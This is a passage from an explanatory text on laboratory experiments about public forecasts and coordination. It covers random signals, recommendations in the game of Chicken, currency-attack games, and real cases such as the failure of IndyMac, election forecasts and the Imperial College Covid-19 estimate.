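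Other experiments agree in part. Fehr and colleagues describe one from 2009 in which groups of three chose between "work" and "strike" after one of the two was announced at random. Working was better for everyone and at least as safe as striking, and the groups moved towards it whatever the announcement. Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2019), in *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, studied a model economy in which a firm is more productive when other firms employ more people. Random announcements about productivity coordinated some groups, even though one equilibrium was better for everyone, while others settled permanently into high or low employment.

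Arifovic and Jiang began each bank-run session with six practice rounds, in which they fixed the number of withdrawals so that every forecast came true. This favoured the forecaster, who started the later rounds with a perfect record. The banks also had only ten depositors, and later bank-run experiments with much larger groups found differences between large and small groups that the theory doesn't predict.

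### Public and private signals

Fehr and colleagues tested whether people would follow a random signal without training. In their game, two people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and both lose money in proportion to the square of the distance between their numbers. Any number is an equilibrium if both choose it, and all these equilibria pay the same. The safest choice is 50, because someone who picks it is never more than 50 away from the other person. Groups without a signal quickly settled on 50.

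When both players saw the same random signal, either 0 or 100, they almost always chose that number, although nobody had suggested that they should. With two public signals, they chose the average, so they picked 50 whenever one signal was 0 and the other 100. Coordination suffered when each person also received a private signal, because some people paid attention to it although their partner couldn't see it.

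Fehr and colleagues also tried private signals on their own. In theory, people should ignore these, even if the two players' signals usually match. Suppose they match three quarters of the time, and I see 100. If my partner always plays her signal, she will play 100 with probability 3/4 and 0 with probability 1/4. With a squared penalty, my best choice is the average of what she might play, which is 75. But she can reason the same way, and if she plays 75 or 25 instead of 100 or 0, my best choice becomes 62.5. Repeating the argument brings us both to 50. Yet when the private signals were highly correlated, people often kept playing them. In theory, there is a sharp difference between a signal everyone has seen and one that nearly everyone has seen, but in the laboratory the effect seems to fade gradually.

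Average earnings were highest when people either followed a signal fully or ignored it. They were lowest when people followed it only in part, because some players then acted on it while their partners didn't.

### When people obey a recommendation

A forecaster who names each person's action, as at the gym, is close to giving advice. Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992), in *Credible assignments in coordination games*, ran an early experiment on such advice. Seely, Van Huyck and Battalio (2005), in *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games*, define a *credible assignment* as one that people follow, so it takes experiments to find out which assignments are credible. According to Fehr and colleagues, people in this line of research tended to ignore advice to play a less efficient equilibrium.

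Advice to play the better equilibrium can be very effective. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* tested such advice in a game much like the version of the staying game in which leaving is the safer choice. Without an assignment telling them what to play, most people failed to reach the better equilibrium. With one, most people always reached it, even when they could be only almost sure that everyone had received the same message. Seely and colleagues found it much harder to get people to follow assignments in a game where each could leave the others to pay for something that benefited everyone. Assignments may therefore also work less well for the six neighbours facing a flood.

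Duffy and Feltovich tested advice that was good, bad and impossible to sustain. In Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, 192 people played Chicken against changing opponents, for 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without. A player who went straight got 9 if the other swerved and 0 if they crashed. A player who swerved got 7 if the other swerved too and 3 otherwise. A computer drew a pair of actions at random, with probabilities that everyone knew, and told each player only her own part. Different groups received recommendations from four different lotteries:

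- *Pure equilibria.* One player is told to swerve and the other to go straight, with equal chances for each.
- *Good.* The three cards from Aumann's example, which include one on which both swerve.
- *Bad.* A lottery that sometimes tells both to go straight. Obeying is still a best response if the other player obeys, but both earn less than under the pure equilibria.
- *Not an equilibrium.* A lottery that tells both to swerve 80 percent of the time. It pays best if everyone obeys, but anyone told to swerve would do better to go straight.

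| Recommendations | Average payoff if all obey | Obeyed | Would match by chance | Both obeyed | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 5.39 |
| Pure equilibria | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 45% | 5.65 |
| Good | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Bad | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 27% | 5.18 |
| Not an equilibrium | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 38% | 5.35 |

The chance column shows how often people would match the recommendations if they ignored them and played the mixed equilibrium. People clearly followed only the recommendations that were both an equilibrium and better for them than playing without help. If they had just been trying to please the experimenter, they would have followed the other two lotteries' recommendations as well.

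The first lottery is the most relevant to public forecasts. A player told to go straight could work out that the other had been told to swerve, so both knew the whole announcement, as if the forecaster had published one of the two pure equilibria. Both equilibria are strict, so a fully trusted forecast would have come true every time. It came true for 45 percent of pairs, rising to 52 percent in the last five rounds, far above the 24 percent that chance would give. The gain in earnings was too small for Duffy and Feltovich to rule out luck.

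### When the forecast carries news

In theory, a forecast that also contains information about the state of the world can cause two problems. It can bring back several equilibria where private information would have left only one, and people who want to match each other may give it too much weight.

Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the first worry in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Groups of 15 people decided whether to join an attack on a currency, which succeeded only if enough of them joined. The number needed depended on the state of the economy. In some sessions everyone knew that state exactly, and in others each person had only a private report of it with a small error. In both kinds of session, people attacked when the state was beyond some threshold, and groups with public information agreed *more* closely on where that threshold was. They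 didn't switch erratically between equilibria, even though theory allows many when everyone knows the state exactly.

Camille Cornand and Heinemann examined the second worry in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2014), an experiment based on Morris and Shin's model. Participants gave a public signal more weight than an equally precise private one, as the theory predicts, but less than the equilibrium weight. The results are consistent with people reasoning about how others will use the signal, but only for a step or two.

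That difference affects whether a poor forecast does harm. In the earlier example with r = 0.75, the noisiest forecast warranted a weight of 11 percent, but people gave it 33 percent in equilibrium, which left them worse off than with no forecast. Suppose instead that each person expects the others to use the 11 percent weight and reasons no further. Each person's best weight is then 0.75 × 0.111 + (1 − 0.75 × 0.111) × 0.111, or about 19 percent. The average squared error is now 0.94, slightly lower than the 1.00 with no forecast. A bad forecast does less harm when people reason less deeply about each other, so the case for withholding forecasts is even weaker in practice than Svensson's calculations suggested.

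### Banks, elections and epidemics

Outside the laboratory, nobody chooses forecasts at random. People usually predict a bank's failure because the bank is in trouble, and it may then fail because of either the prediction or the trouble.

On 26 June 2008, US senator Charles Schumer released a letter that questioned whether the bank IndyMac could survive. Depositors began to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank on 11 July. Arifovic and Jiang mention that the letter was blamed for the panic. The rush of withdrawals so soon after the letter is reasonable evidence that it affected when the bank failed. But IndyMac had already lost heavily on risky mortgages, so it might have failed without the letter. To separate the letter's effect from that of the losses, we would need to compare IndyMac with an equally weak bank that wasn't the subject of such a letter.

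Statisticians have tried something similar with large samples. They predict failures from the condition of the banks and the economy, then treat whatever they can't explain as possible panic. Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason (2003) did this for the Great Depression. Bad conditions explained the bank failures well in three of the crises, but in early 1933 the risk of failure rose far more than conditions could explain. The unexplained part might come from a self-fulfilling panic or from a weakness in the banks that is missing from the data.

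The same difficulty affects a study of the European debt crisis that Arifovic and Jiang cite. Between January 2009 and October 2011, Greece, Ireland and Portugal paid a smaller interest premium over Germany when politicians used more positive words, and a larger one when they used negative words. Investors may have been reacting to the words, or to the news itself, since politicians sound more cheerful when the news is good.

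Election forecasts are easier to study because researchers can show different forecasts to different people. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that people who saw a candidate's chance of winning became more certain of the result than people who saw the projected share of the vote, and many confused the two numbers. If polls are typically off by two points, a forecast of 52 percent of the vote and a forecast of an 84 percent chance of victory describe the same race, but the second sounds like a much bigger lead. In a game where voting cost money and participants earned more if their side won, fewer people voted when the forecast chance of victory was more lopsided, while projected vote shares had no detectable effect.

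The game is good evidence that forecasts influenced its players, because chance decided who saw which forecast. It is weaker evidence about real elections, because its players had no reason to vote except to win money, whereas many real voters also feel a duty to vote or enjoy supporting their side. Westwood and colleagues also used survey data from the 2016 election, in which people who expected a decisive result were less likely to report voting. But those people may have differed in other ways from people who expected a close race. We can't tell from either result whether forecasts changed who won.

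In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die of Covid-19 if nobody did anything to slow the disease. The government ordered a lockdown a week later. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, Philippe van Basshuysen and three co-authors (2021) argue that the model may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individuals' own precautions. They suggest that such a model can count as successful if it changes the course of the epidemic for the better, even though that change makes its predictions harder to check.

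The estimate described a country that took no precautions, so the much lower number of deaths that followed doesn't show that it was wrong. The lower number doesn't prove the model's influence either, because people in Britain had also seen reports of overwhelmed hospitals in Italy, and other governments were already closing schools and shops. The best evidence of influence would be a change in behaviour that began just after the estimate appeared and didn't occur in places with the same news but no such estimate.

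### Do people best-respond to the forecast?

The theory assumes that people believe the forecast and then choose whatever is best if it is right. The experiments support the second part of this assumption more than the first. Depositors who kept waiting after forecasts of a run didn't believe the forecasts, but they were making the best choice given what the other depositors were actually doing.

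Doubt about other people also explains much of the disobedience in Chicken, though the doubt was sometimes excessive. Going straight earns more on average than swerving if the chance that the other player will swerve is above 60 percent. In Duffy and Feltovich's first lottery, 78 percent of the players told to swerve did so. Players told to go straight would have earned about 7.0 points on average by obeying, compared with 6.1 for swerving, but 43 percent of them swerved anyway. Either they underestimated how obedient the others would be, or they disliked the risk of a crash enough to give up almost a point.

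*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, a 2007 experiment by Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma, separates doubt about whether a partner will follow advice from other reasons for ignoring it. The players also received private advice in a game of Chicken, and they were reluctant to follow some of it when their partners were human. They followed it when their partners were robots that always obeyed. They still did so when another person received the robot's earnings, so envy or a sense of fairness hadn't caused them to disobey. They were willing to best-respond once they were sure what the other player would do.

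But a forecaster doesn't need everyone to believe her. Suppose a share s of the depositors in Arifovic and Jiang's bank do what the forecast suggests, and the rest do the opposite. After a forecast of few withdrawals, a share s will wait, so waiting pays if s is above the required share. After a forecast of many withdrawals, only 1 − s will wait, so withdrawing pays if 1 − s is below the required share. So following both kinds of forecast pays only if s is above 70 percent when the required share is 70 percent, above 80 percent when it is 20 percent, and above 90 percent when it is 90 percent.

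In the four sessions where the forecasts kept working, between 78 and 96 percent of choices agreed with them. That was enough when the required share was 70 percent, but most of those groups would have fallen short if it had been 90. In the two sessions where the forecasts stopped working, only 40 and 29 percent of choices agreed with forecasts of few withdrawals. The required share can't be the whole explanation, because the 20 percent groups needed only slightly more followers than the 70 percent groups and ignored forecasts of a run almost from the start. The 20 percent groups had a safe and profitable alternative that didn't depend on the forecaster.
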